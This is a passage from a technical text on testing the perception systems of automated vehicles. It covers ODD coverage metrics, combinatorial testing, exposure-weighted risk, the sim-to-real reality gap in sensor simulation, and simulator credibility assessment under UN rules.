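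Mohamed and Huang found the same problem with detectors. They trained models on up to 270,000 images, either clear or with artificial fog. The fog-trained models did better than the clear-weather models on artificial fog. But on 1,140 images of real fog, the two fog-trained models did slightly worse, with mAPs of 0.063 and 0.059 compared with 0.065 for the clear-weather model. All three scores are so low that the change of dataset probably accounts for much of the failure. Still, a developer who had relied on the artificial test would have wrongly expected fog training to give a clear advantage in real fog.

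In 93 per cent of 440 comparisons, people judged Mohamed and Huang's images of artificial fog more realistic than those of an older method. But detectors trained first on either kind of image and then on real fog performed about equally well. A developer therefore cannot validate artificial fog by its appearance and has to compare its effect on the model with that of real fog, which still requires labelled recordings of real fog.

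## Measuring how much of the operating conditions has been tested

A perfect score on a test dataset leaves open how the model performs in conditions that the dataset lacks. Developers therefore also report coverage, the share of a chosen set of conditions or behaviours that their tests have reached:

coverage = items tested / items in the chosen set

A claim of "95 per cent coverage" means little unless the reader knows what was counted. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) explain in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* that test kilometres and counts of simulated runs do not measure coverage, because there is no total to divide them by.

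### One test campaign, seven scores

Suppose the developer of the city taxi divides its conditions into three levels of light (day, dusk, lit night) and three of rain (none, light, moderate). The testers stage pedestrian crossings in all three levels of rain by day, but only on dry streets at dusk and at night.

| What the testers count | Chosen set | Tested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD attribute values | Three levels of light, three of rain | 6 of 6 | 100% |
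| Combinations of values | Every pairing of light and rain | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| Scenarios | Ten ways in which a pedestrian can enter the road | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Parameter ranges | Five bands of car speed up to 50 km/h | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Behaviours | Eight urban driving behaviours | 1 of 8 | 13% |
| Exposure | All the taxi's encounters with pedestrians | Combinations that make up 94% of encounters | 94% |
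| Exposure-weighted risk | The same encounters, weighted by danger | Combinations that carry 61% of the risk | 61% |

The last row assumes that an encounter in any of the four untested combinations is ten times as dangerous as an encounter in the others. Those four then account for about 39 per cent of the risk, though they make up only 6 per cent of encounters. All seven scores are correct, so a company that publishes only one can choose the most favourable.

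The behaviours come from a list of 21 by Shinde and colleagues: eight for motorways, eight for cities and five for hubs such as freight depots. A staged crossing tests whether the car avoids pedestrians, but not whether it can make an unprotected left turn, where it has to detect oncoming traffic and people on the crossing at the same time. Shinde and colleagues know of no published metric for how fully a set of scenarios covers such a list.

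Real data can produce equally large differences. De Gelder and colleagues took highD, a dataset of vehicle movements that drones filmed above German motorways, and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as another vehicle cutting in. They also attached 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane right". For each pairing of a tag with a category, they counted the scenarios, N, and capped the count at a required number n:

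coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

The cap stops common scenarios from making up for rare ones. One pairing occurred 102,308 times and another only 12 times, but with n = 10 both count as fully covered and the overall score is 100 per cent. A different measure, the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, gave about 75 per cent for the same data. In the remaining quarter, either there was no other vehicle or no nearby vehicle fitted any of the ten categories. Adding a category for "no vehicle ahead" would raise this score to 100 per cent without any new recordings. De Gelder and colleagues warn that a category as vague as "driving on a motorway" would do the same.

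### Ten attributes with five values each

A realistic ODD has many more attributes than light and rain. With ten attributes of five values each, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one minute per test, running them all once would take over 18 years.

Pairwise testing is the usual way to reduce this number. It requires every value of each attribute to occur at least once with every value of every other attribute. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests.

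The tests cannot fit together that neatly. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 29 tests as the minimum for seven attributes, so ten need at least as many. In *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010) found a set of 38 tests for twelve attributes, and removing two attributes leaves a valid set for ten. So 38 tests are enough to cover every pair of attribute values in an ODD with nearly ten million combinations.

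The saving comes at the cost of larger combinations. Suppose a perception model can handle any two of a low sun, a wet road and dark clothing, but misses the pedestrian when all three coincide, because the sun reflects off the road and the coat disappears in the glare. With two values per attribute, four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Sun | Road | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Dry | Light |
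| 2 | High | Wet | Dark |
| 3 | Low | Dry | Dark |
| 4 | Low | Wet | Light |

The model passes all four tests, and pairwise coverage is 100 per cent, but none of the tests contains the fatal combination. With five values per attribute, any three attributes have 125 combinations, and 38 tests can cover at most 38 of them.

Testers can instead require every combination of three values. For each of the five values of one attribute, the tests must then cover all pairs of values among the other nine attributes. That takes at least 29 tests per value, so the total is at least 145. Running that many tests is feasible in simulation, and *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, by Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, describes tools for generating such sets. But the tests can still miss a failure that occurs only when four conditions are combined.

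The case for testing small combinations of values rests on experience with conventional software. *Combinatorial Software Testing*, in LogiGear Magazine, reports that a single value caused roughly 40 per cent of failures in a web server, two values together caused another 30 per cent, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90 per cent in total. Pairwise testing could therefore have missed about 30 per cent of the failures. There is little reason to expect the same proportions in a neural network, where many small influences can add up to a missed detection.

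A software fault of this kind also tends to appear whenever its conditions occur, so one test can reveal it. But if a perception model misses the pedestrian in one of every five encounters with low sun, wet road and dark clothing, it has an 80 per cent chance of passing a single test of that combination. Combinatorial coverage is useful for finding failures, but one successful test per combination is very weak evidence that the model works under those conditions.

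### From an ODD to test cases

To turn an ODD into a set of combinations, engineers have to decide what to count. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) sets out a sequence of steps, which would work like this for the city taxi:

1. Reduce the number of attributes, for example by merging mist and spray into "visibility".
2. Identify dependencies, such as rain making the road wet.
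3. Rule out impossible combinations, such as a low sun at night.
4. Divide continuous quantities into bands, such as rain below and above 2.5 millimetres an hour.
5. Compare the remaining combinations with the scenarios that the testers have run.

The first four steps all change the denominator of the coverage ratio. A developer who merges two bands or excludes a combination raises the ratio without running another test, so an assessor needs the reasons for each decision as well as the final ratio.

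Shinde and colleagues also cross the combinations with the behaviours on their list, so that each test gives the car something to do. Their worked example is a lane change at night in the rain, on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.6, while another vehicle cuts in with 1.5 seconds to a collision. Because of the rain and darkness, they raise the required minimum time to collision by 20 per cent, a figure they offer only as an illustration. The same condition can therefore affect both the test setup and how well the car has to perform.

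### A locomotive and a cube

*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (Schäfer and Cichon, 2025) covers every step from an ODD to individual test runs, using a simulated shunting locomotive. It divides the ODD into small sections called micro-ODDs and starts with a simple one, a single route through the Munich North marshalling yard in sunshine between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. The locomotive has to move from one track to another and stop.

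They represent every obstacle, whether a person, an animal or lost cargo, as a cube with edges of 0.5 to 3 metres. The smallest cube matches the smallest object the system must recognise, and the largest is roughly the size of a freight wagon. They then divide the route wherever a new element appears, such as a signal or a set of points, which gives four scenarios. The locomotive must stop for a cube on its own track and drive past one on a neighbouring track. The four scenarios have eight variants in total, and each variant has seven settings, from no cube to a 3-metre cube in half-metre steps, which makes 56 runs.

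In the closed-loop runs, a game engine produced lidar, camera and positioning data, the driving software KaITrain reacted, and a vehicle model calculated the movement that determined the next view. KaITrain groups nearby lidar points into clusters and stops if a cluster lies in its path. It detected cubes smaller than 2 metres reliably and cubes of about 2 metres intermittently, but with the default settings it did not detect larger ones. Testers who assumed that small objects are the hardest to detect might never have tried a wagon-sized cube.

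The runs also exposed faults outside obstacle detection. KaITrain sometimes stopped for cubes on a neighbouring track because its map used only 27 points for 1.5 kilometres of track, which misplaced the curves. It also drove past its destination when no obstacle was in the way, because its developers had not implemented stopping there.

Schäfer and Cichon suggest that using generic shapes could avoid having to prove that a list of obstacles is complete. This is plausible for software like KaITrain's obstacle detection, which has no learned classifier and only checks whether something occupies the track. A camera-based neural network also responds to colour, texture and posture, which tests with plain cubes do not vary, so success with cubes would not be evidence that it detects a person in a dark coat. The 56 runs also cover only one route in fine weather. Adding rain, darkness and other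 routes would multiply the micro-ODDs, leaving a long list of small domains in place of the combinations that the method had split up.

### Traffic scenes as graphs

Lists of attributes are poor at describing how road users are arranged. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents each scene as a network in which each point is a road user with a type, a speed and a position on a map of lanes. Each connection records that one road user is ahead of another, behind it, or in a neighbouring or oncoming lane. The method ignores distant pairs and leaves out redundant connections. In a line of three cars, for example, it does not connect the first to the third because both are already connected to the second.

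One study drew 18 small graphs of typical situations, such as a car following another while a third drives alongside. It searched for these patterns in 17,000 real scenes from Argoverse 2, recorded in six US cities, and in 2,050 scenes generated for the study in the CARLA simulator. Overall, the patterns covered 62 per cent of the road users, so more than a third did not belong to any situation on the hand-made list.

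The comparison also showed gaps in the simulated data. One pattern, in which a vehicle leaves the lane ahead at a junction, occurred in 8.2 per cent of real scenes but only 0.3 per cent of simulated ones. Simple following was more common in simulation, at 42.3 per cent against 31.8 per cent of real scenes. Even within patterns that both datasets contained, the simulation lacked some speeds, such as neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second, and a tester who checked only for the patterns would have missed this.

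The paper also reports that some patterns rarely occur together in simulation. Following combined with overtaking appears in 15.2 per cent of real scenes but only 1.8 per cent of simulated ones. This result is harder to interpret because overtaking is not among the 18 patterns the paper lists. Because Mühlenstädt and Bause generated their traffic largely at random, the gaps between real and simulated scenes also do not show what CARLA could produce.

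To avoid depending on a hand-made list, the paper trains a neural network to convert each graph into 192 numbers, so that similar scenes lie close together. Testers could then look for regions that contain many real scenes but no simulated ones. The paper checks the method mainly by displaying neighbouring scenes and plotting the results. It does not measure whether the method finds the gaps already identified.

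The main limitation for perception is that the graphs omit weather, lighting, clothing and partial concealment. A scene at noon and the same scene at night in the rain have identical graphs. Users can add attributes to the graphs, but they first have to know which ones matter.

### Does high coverage show that the model is safe?

Passing tests that cover 98 per cent of the combinations of attributes in the ODD shows that a model is safe in the ODD only if three assumptions hold, and each can fail. The list of attributes must include everything that strongly affects the model. The model must perform about equally well throughout each combination, or cell, and the untested 2 per cent must carry little risk.

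Engineers choose attributes that make sense to people, but a neural network may depend on other features. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that the detector ALFNet missed far more pedestrians when their left ankle was hidden. An ODD usually lists pedestrians but not whether their ankles are visible, so a test suite could reach full coverage without including any pedestrian whose ankles are hidden.

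Some researchers try to solve this by measuring coverage inside the network, such as the share of its artificial neurons that the tests activate, though a test can activate a neuron even when the network gives the wrong answer. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, accepts that such measures can reveal systematic errors but argues that they do not show whether the model works in its intended environment.

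Miss rates can also vary widely within a cell. Suppose that 90 per cent of encounters in the "dusk, light rain" cell are easy, with a miss rate of 0.1 per cent, and the rest involve glare, with a miss rate of 10 per cent. The overall miss rate for the cell is 1.09 per cent. If testers stage 300 encounters, all without glare, they have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no misses, in which case the cell counts as covered and passed.

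Wiesbrock proposes dividing the cells further until the failure rate is likely the same throughout each one, a condition he calls the uniformity hypothesis. He concedes that developers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources.

Finally, cells differ in how often they occur and how dangerous they are. Wiesbrock illustrates the effect of frequency with a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent accuracy, and one with the opposite mix measures 86 per cent. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, accuracy would be 90.7 per cent. Similarly, a pairwise suite typically includes each level of light about equally often, however rare that level is on the road, so its pass rate does not estimate the pass rate in traffic.

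Simple averages can also hide how serious a gap is. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) scores scenario-generation tools on six equally weighted dimensions, including the presence of vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. A tool with the lowest mark on that dimension and full marks on the other five would still score 85 out of 100.

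### Finding and weighting what the tests have missed

Developers can look for missing attributes by working backwards from harm to its causes. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) does this for an object detector in automated valet parking. It breaks a hazardous event down into contributing events and links each to measurable conditions, such as rain intensity or fog density. An assessor can then see why each attribute is on the list, but the list can only include causes that the analysts have thought of.

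Recorded data can supply others. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives the boundaries of the operating conditions from data. It does not use neural networks to detect unfamiliar inputs, because the networks would need their own training, assurance and ODD. The same caution applies to finding gaps with learned graph comparisons. Looking for common features among a model's missed detections is more direct and could have revealed the hidden ankles, but somebody must first find and label the misses.

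No search can show that the list is complete, but statistics can estimate how much of the traffic falls into categories that the data do not yet contain. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of the wartime work on German ciphers, uses the categories seen exactly once. As *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) explains, the estimated probability of meeting an unseen category is

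unseen share ≈ categories seen exactly once / number of observations

If a fleet records 10,000 encounters with pedestrians and 120 combinations of conditions occur only once, about 1.2 per cent of future encounters will involve a combination that the fleet has not recorded. A taxi that meets ten pedestrians an hour would have such an encounter roughly every eight hours.

The formula assumes that the encounters are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. If a fleet stays in the garage during storms, the formula will underestimate the unseen share. Coarse categories also produce an underestimate. If merging the bands of light leaves only 30 combinations that occur once, the estimate falls to 0.3 per cent, although the driving conditions have not changed. The estimate also cannot reveal an attribute that nobody records.

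Seeing a condition once is a low standard for testing. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a general method for machine learning, sets a minimum number of examples per condition and estimates the share of future use that will occur in conditions with fewer. A developer who wants to rule out miss rates above 1 per cent could set the minimum at 300 independent encounters. A condition with 20 recordings would then be a blind spot, even though an ordinary coverage score would count it as covered.

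To account for exposure, Wiesbrock assigns every cell a probability and draws test cases in proportion. Entering millions of probabilities by hand would be impossible to maintain, so engineers specify how common each value is and how attributes depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the rest. He demonstrates the modelling for automated trains. If w is the share of encounters in a cell and p the miss rate there, the overall miss rate is

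P = Σ (w × p), summed over all cells

The formula also shows how untested cells limit a safety claim. In the city taxi's test campaign, 94 per cent of encounters fall into tested combinations. Even if the model never missed a pedestrian in those, the overall miss rate could be as high as 6 per cent, because the developer has no results for the rest.

Wiesbrock is right that a combinatorial suite gives a misleading overall rate, but drawing all tests in proportion to exposure leaves too few in rare, dangerous conditions. Running extra tests in those conditions and weighting the results by exposure avoids both problems, as with test datasets. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), which concerns aircraft, treats covering all combinations of conditions and matching their expected distribution as two separate requirements.

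### What a justified target would need

De Gelder and colleagues leave the choice of a coverage threshold to future research, and the UN rules do not set one. A threshold such as 95 per cent has no safety meaning by itself, because it does not specify how many tests each cell needs or which cells the developer may leave out. Justifying a target would mean starting from the risk that society will accept and working out what tests that requires.

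Suppose a developer allows each combination of light and rain to contribute at most one missed pedestrian per 100,000 encounters across all conditions. Dry daylight accounts for 60 per cent of encounters, so its miss rate must be below 0.0017 per cent. Showing this takes about 180,000 independent encounters without a miss, by the zero-failure bound. Dusk in the rain accounts for 1 per cent of encounters, so a miss rate of 0.1 per cent would be enough, and showing that takes about 3,000 such encounters.

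This allocation controls the total number of misses, but it allows the miss rate for pedestrians to be 60 times as high at dusk in the rain as in dry daylight. If a miss at dusk in the rain is also ten times as likely to kill, the developer should tighten the limit there to 0.01 per cent, which takes 30,000 encounters to test. Even then, the permitted miss rate is six times as high as in dry daylight. A target therefore also needs a maximum miss rate that applies in every condition, however rare. If the developer cannot gather enough evidence for a condition, it can remove that condition from the ODD, provided that the car can recognise and avoid it.

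These numbers are manageable only because the grid has nine cells. With ten attributes of five values each, 300 encounters per cell would total 2.9 billion. To set a practical target, the developer therefore has to treat many combinations as equivalent and support that assumption with evidence. One check is to split a cell by an attribute missing from the original list, such as glare or the visibility of a pedestrian's legs, and compare the miss rates in the two halves. If they differ clearly, the cell is too coarse and the developer has to test each half separately.

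## Simulation and whether its results hold on the road

A coverage analysis might show that the city taxi's tests include only a handful of pedestrians at dusk, in the rain, with headlamp glare. Collecting 300 such encounters on the road could take years. A simulator can generate them overnight without endangering anyone, and testers can repeat each one after every software update. If the simulator builds the scene from a list of objects, the ground truth is also exact, because the simulator placed every pedestrian.

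A simulated test differs from the corresponding real one because a program produces the perception model's input. Engineers call this difference the reality gap. It matters for a safety claim only if it changes what the model detects.

### Four ways to make sensor data

Physics-based simulation starts from a three-dimensional model of the street. For the camera, a renderer calculates how light from lamps and sky reaches the lens, and a sensor model adds blur, exposure and noise. For lidar, the program traces laser pulses to the nearest surface and calculates how much light returns. Radar models trace radio waves in a similar way. Testers can change almost everything, including the weather, a pedestrian's coat and the height of the lidar. But the simulated street contains only what somebody has modelled, so it often lacks unusual sights, such as a worker carrying a door.

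Open-loop tests use log replay. The data are real, including details such as raindrops on the lens, but testers can change very little about them and cannot move the viewpoint. Some simulators allow more variation. VISTA 2.0, one of the systems covered in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, generates new sensor views from real recordings as a simulated car moves.

Neural reconstruction turns recordings into a scene that a virtual camera can move through. There are two main techniques. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that returns a colour and a density for any point in space. Gaussian splatting stores the scene as a large number of soft-edged, translucent ellipsoids, which are quicker to draw. Both calculate the colour C of a pixel by adding up the pieces of the scene along the line of sight, starting with the nearest:

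C = Σ cᵢ × αᵢ × (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of a piece and αᵢ its opacity, so each piece contributes only the light that the pieces in front of it let through. Training adjusts colours and opacities until the calculated pictures match the recorded ones. The result can look excellent near the recorded path, but if the car under test swerves two metres to the left, the virtual camera faces the side of a parked van that no real camera recorded, and the picture may smear. The colours also include the lighting at the time of recording, so darkening a street recorded on a dry afternoon does not add the reflections of headlamps on wet asphalt.

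Generative world models depart furthest from recorded data. These neural networks are trained on large amounts of driving data and generate the next moments of sensor data from the previous ones, the car's actions and often a text prompt or a sketch of the scene. Testers can ask for heavy rain or a child with a scooter without modelling either by hand. But they lose exact ground truth, because the child in the prompt may be missing from the output, change shape, or pass behind a van and never reappear.

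### Rain, fog and glare in a simulator

Bad weather affects each sensor differently, so a simulator needs a separate model for each of the effects below.

| Sensor | Rain | Fog | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Drops on the lens; a road that mirrors headlamps | Contrast that falls with distance; halos around lamps | Saturated pixels; lens flare; an exposure that leaves the rest too dark |
| Lidar | Weaker echoes; spray behind vehicles | Weaker echoes; false ones from droplets near the sensor | Noise from sunlight at the laser's wavelength |
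| Radar | A film of water on the cover | Very little | Nothing from the sun |

A simulator may reproduce the effects of weather on only some sensors. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* found CARLA in 45 of 235 studies, more than any other simulator. According to the documentation for CARLA's 0.9 series, changing the weather affects only the camera images. If a tester selects heavy rain and adjusts nothing else, the camera images show rain but the lidar data is the same as on a dry day, so a model that fuses the two will do better than it would on the road.

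Fog shows how a plausible shortcut can mislead. Visibility is roughly the distance at which contrast has fallen to 5 per cent, so in fog with visibility V, the share of contrast left at distance R is

contrast left = exp(−3R / V)

In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a pedestrian 40 metres away keeps 30 per cent of their contrast in the camera image. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so if fog weakens the laser about as much as visible light, the echo has only 9 per cent of its clear-air strength (exp(−6R/V), where R is the distance and V is the visibility). A simulator that applied the camera's 30 per cent to both sensors would make the lidar echo more than three times too strong. If it also left out the false echoes from nearby droplets, tests would miss the false detections they can cause.

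Radar is hard to simulate even in fine weather. Automotive radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, and two echoes cancel out when their paths differ by half a wavelength. Engineers therefore can't predict the strength of a van's echo from a digital model whose panels are accurate to a centimetre, and have to rely partly on statistical models fitted to measurements. Multiple reflections, which create ghost objects, make radar even harder to simulate.

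The other methods also have problems with weather. Log replay contains real rain, but only in the amounts that fell during recording. Neural reconstruction tends to build the weather into the scene. It also assumes that the scene is stable, but falling drops differ in every frame. A world model can produce convincing fog because it has learned what fog looks like, but nothing ensures that the camera contrast and lidar echoes correspond to the same visibility.

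### False confidence and false alarms

Fidelity, realism, validity and credibility are different properties of a simulation, though people often use the words interchangeably. Fidelity is how accurately a model reproduces selected properties of the real thing, such as the number of lidar points on a pedestrian. Realism is a broader resemblance to real scenes or behaviour. A simulation is valid if it is accurate enough for the conclusion testers want to draw. Credibility is the trust that a manufacturer has justified to somebody else, usually with documents and comparisons. A plain grey dummy with the right shape and reflectivity could be valid for testing lidar range without being realistic, while a photorealistic street could be useless for the same test.

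A simulator that is easier than real driving creates false confidence, because the system passes tests that it would fail on the road. If the simulator is harder than real driving, or unrealistic in some other way, it creates false alarms, and engineers spend time fixing faults that exist only in simulation.

| | Fails on the road | Passes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 8 | 4 |
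| Passes in simulation | 8 | 180 |

The verdicts agree in 188 of 200 cases, or 94 per cent, but a simulator that passed everything would have reached 92 per cent. The simulator missed half of the 16 real failures, and a third of the simulated failures were false alarms. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* therefore calls for benchmarks that publish the whole table, separately for routine cases and for those close to the pass mark. It adds that stricter pass marks in simulation can reduce false confidence, though they also produce more false alarms.

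A simulator can match a perception model's failure rate on real images without reproducing the same failures. Suppose a detector misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrians in real images and 100 of the same 1,000 in simulated copies. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, only about ten pedestrians would appear in both. The simulator would give the correct overall miss rate but would barely help identify which pedestrians the detector misses in real images.

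Realistic pictures do not rule this out. In the fog experiments by Mohamed and Huang, people strongly preferred one kind of artificial fog, yet it gave detectors no clear advantage. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), however, found some evidence that similarity to real images matters. In *Are NeRFs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, they ran object detectors and a mapping model on real images and on neural reconstructions of them. Two measures of image similarity, FID and LPIPS, were strong indicators of how much the models' performance differed. Both use a neural network to process the images, but FID then compares the statistics of two collections, while LPIPS compares individual pairs. Such scores could help a developer choose between reconstructions, but they are averages, so a reconstruction can score well even if it blurs a pedestrian the vehicle needs to detect.

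### How researchers have checked the reality gap

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, the mapping study already cited, gives the broadest account of these checks. A database search on 4 May 2026 returned 4,195 publications in English from 2018 onwards. Removing those without verifiable peer review left 3,186. Three reviewers then excluded 2,899 as irrelevant and 52 as surveys, leaving 235 studies that measure the reality gap or try to reduce it. The reviewers divided up most of the screening, so only one person judged many of the papers. Industrial reports are also missing, which matters because manufacturers may have the best comparisons and publish few of them.

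Of the 235 studies in the mapping, 105 target perception. Of these, 56 cover cameras, 23 lidar and only 10 radar, and the remaining 16 combine sensors. The mapping reports how studies checked their claims for all 235 together, not separately for perception, and many studies used several methods.

| Method of checking | Studies |
|---|---|
| Direct or matched comparison of simulation and reality | 132 |
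| Performance of the driving system or of a task such as detection | 130 |
| Comparison of quantities or distributions | 65 |
| Similarity of features or image quality | 24 |
| Human or qualitative judgement | 21 |
| No substantive check | 16 |

More than half of the studies thus made some direct comparison with reality, but most looked at only one stage of the process from sensor data to safety outcomes. The mapping groups metrics into four families: sensor and perception measures (107 studies), driving behaviour (96), vehicle dynamics (37) and safety outcomes such as collisions (34). Of these studies, 61 use at least two families, nine use at least three, and three use all four. These counts imply that 140 use exactly one.

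The mapping does not explain the low number, but its data suggest that many studies lacked the necessary equipment. In 147 of the 235 studies, the reference used for comparison had no steering, braking or vehicle dynamics, and in 152 it had no control hardware or driving software. Ninety-one studies report no physical equipment at all. A recorded dataset is enough to compare detection accuracy, but comparing when the car brakes requires a vehicle, a track and permission to use both.

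A study can also use both families of metrics without tracing how an error in one affects the other. Suppose a simulated road reflects too little light, so the model detects a pedestrian 0.2 seconds earlier than it would in reality. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres in that time. The simulated test result is wrong only if the simulated car stops with less than 2.8 metres to spare, so the same sensor error can change the result in some scenarios but not others. The mapping could not determine how many studies trace errors in this way.

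### Experiments that ran the same test in both worlds

The best-known matched study with a full-size car is *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020). They described pedestrian crossings in a language for specifying scenarios, searched a simulator for safe and unsafe cases, and re-enacted some of them at a test facility in California. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system. On the track, 62.5 per cent of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3 per cent of those that were safe in simulation were also safe.

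So the simulator was useful for choosing which cases to run in the limited track time, but the result is much weaker as evidence of safety. The smallest counts that give these percentages are 5 of 8 and 14 of 15. If those were the actual numbers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of "safe" cases that turn out unsafe would extend up to 32 per cent. The experiment also tested perception, planning and control together, so matching outcomes do not mean that the simulated and real sensors produced the same detections.

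*Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of the sensor from differences in traffic by using a simulated dataset with the same scenarios as a real one. Even with matching scenarios, detectors trained on the simulated point clouds lost around 14 per cent in average precision on real data. Adding a simple noise model to the simulator reduced the loss, while thinning out the points to imitate real physics made no difference. The study measured how well training carries over to real data, so it does not show whether a test in simulation would give the same result on the road.

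*Towards Zero Domain Gap* (2023), a lidar study by Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues from the developer Waabi, examined which details of a simulation matter to a driving system. The team reconstructed real scenes digitally, simulated lidar in them, and changed one aspect of the simulation at a time. Motion blur, the reflectance of materials and the exact shape of road users all mattered. Such an experiment is more useful to a tester than a general realism score because it indicates what to model better. Waabi sells technology that relies heavily on simulation, so independent replication would be welcome.

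In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) used a small physical vehicle with a camera and lidar, together with its digital twin, to compare four ways of testing: pure simulation, a real vehicle in a virtual environment, a mixture of real and virtual sensor input, and fully real driving. Some failures that appeared in one way of testing did not appear in another. Mixed reality made the sensor input more realistic while keeping the tests safe. Tests with a small vehicle indoors can show why results differ between ways of testing, but their figures cannot be used to predict how a taxi's perception model behaves in traffic.

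None of these experiments resolves the taxi developer's original question about dusk and rain. Matched tests are difficult in bad weather because testers cannot control the conditions. Chambers that produce artificial rain, fog or spray avoid this problem, but only three of the 235 mapped studies used one. In the weather comparison by Agnihotri and colleagues, performance in artificial fog was a poor predictor of performance in real fog. Evidence that simulation results hold on the road is therefore most limited for the conditions in which developers most need simulation.

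### Correcting a simulator with a few real tests

A simulator with a known error can still save physical tests. The mapping mentions Sim2Val, a method that pairs some simulated runs with real ones and uses a statistical technique called control variates. In its standard form, the technique estimates the real average as

estimate = real mean of the paired runs + β × (simulated mean of all runs − simulated mean of the paired runs)

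Suppose testers stage 100 crossings on a track and simulate the same 100, along with 10,000 others. In the paired runs, the average detection distance is 34 metres on the track and 38 metres in simulation. The average over all simulated runs is 36 metres. With β = 1, the estimate is 34 + (36 − 38) = 32 metres. The simulator's 4-metre overestimate cancels out, and the formula also corrects for the staged crossings being easier than average.

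The saving depends on the correlation ρ between paired results. With the best choice of β and a very large number of simulated runs, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its former value. At a correlation of 0.9, the 100 track runs give an estimate as precise as about 530 track runs would without simulation. At 0.5, the equivalent is about 133, which would hardly justify the cost of the simulator. The paired runs must also be a fair sample of the situations in the larger simulated set. Track runs in dry conditions cannot correct 10,000 simulated crossings in fog, because the simulator's error in fog may be quite different from its error in dry conditions.

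### Making rare events common

Most simulated driving is as uneventful as real driving, so testers look for ways to concentrate on dangerous moments. Importance sampling does this without distorting the final failure rate. Let P(x) be the probability of a situation x in ordinary traffic, Q(x) its probability in the accelerated test, and F(x) equal to 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. The estimated failure rate from n runs is

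p ≈ (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

The ratio P/Q reduces the weight of each failure in proportion to how much the test has increased the situation's frequency. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van at dusk in the rain, and the model misses one in ten of these pedestrians. Such misses occur once in 100,000 encounters. If the tester includes the situation in half of all runs, each miss has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 runs, there will be about 500 of these crossings and 50 misses. The formula then gives 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001, the correct rate. Observing 50 misses in ordinary simulated traffic would have taken about five million runs.

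Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) developed the idea much further in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, published in *Nature*. Starting from data on normal driving, they trained simulated vehicles to make hostile manoeuvres when these would be most informative. To make the training manageable, they removed the uneventful moments and connected the critical ones. The resulting tests were 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as ordinary ones. They demonstrated the method on an urban and a motorway test track, with a real automated car surrounded by simulated vehicles.

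This is an impressive gain for testing decisions in traffic, but it provides little evidence about perception, because the surrounding vehicles were simulated and gave the car's cameras and lidar nothing to detect. The estimate is also unbiased only in the sense that it converges on the failure rate in the modelled traffic.

Accelerated testing increases exposure only to the hazards included in the model. If the simulator never puts a raindrop on the lens, then P(x) is zero for every situation with a wet lens, and those situations contribute nothing to the sum however long the test runs. Errors in the model also distort the estimated failure rate. If pedestrians step out from behind vans at dusk in the rain five times as often as the tester assumed, the estimate for that part of the failure rate is a fifth of its true value. If the real miss rate in this situation is 30 per cent and the simulated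 one is 10 per cent, that error alone makes the estimate a third of its true value. More runs narrow the confidence interval but do not correct these errors.

### How a credibility assessment works

The UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible. A proposal of June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would also require them to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain, meaning all the programs and models behind a virtual test. One detailed procedure is already public in Annex 5 of UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance and appears in the European Union's official journal. Most of the procedure consists of recommendations. It would apply to simulated pedestrian crossings at dusk in the rain as follows.

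| Step | What the manufacturer documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Every release of the toolchain, with the versions that produced data for approval | Which version of the rain model produced each crossing |
| Expertise | The competence of the people who validate and use the toolchain | Training on the limits of the rain model |
| Data pedigree | The origin and quality of the data behind the models, and a trail from inputs to outputs | Track runs in measured rain, with the noise of each sensor |
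| Scope | Purpose, assumptions, limits and the tolerated difference from reality | Crossings at up to 50 km/h; detection distance within 5 metres of the real one |
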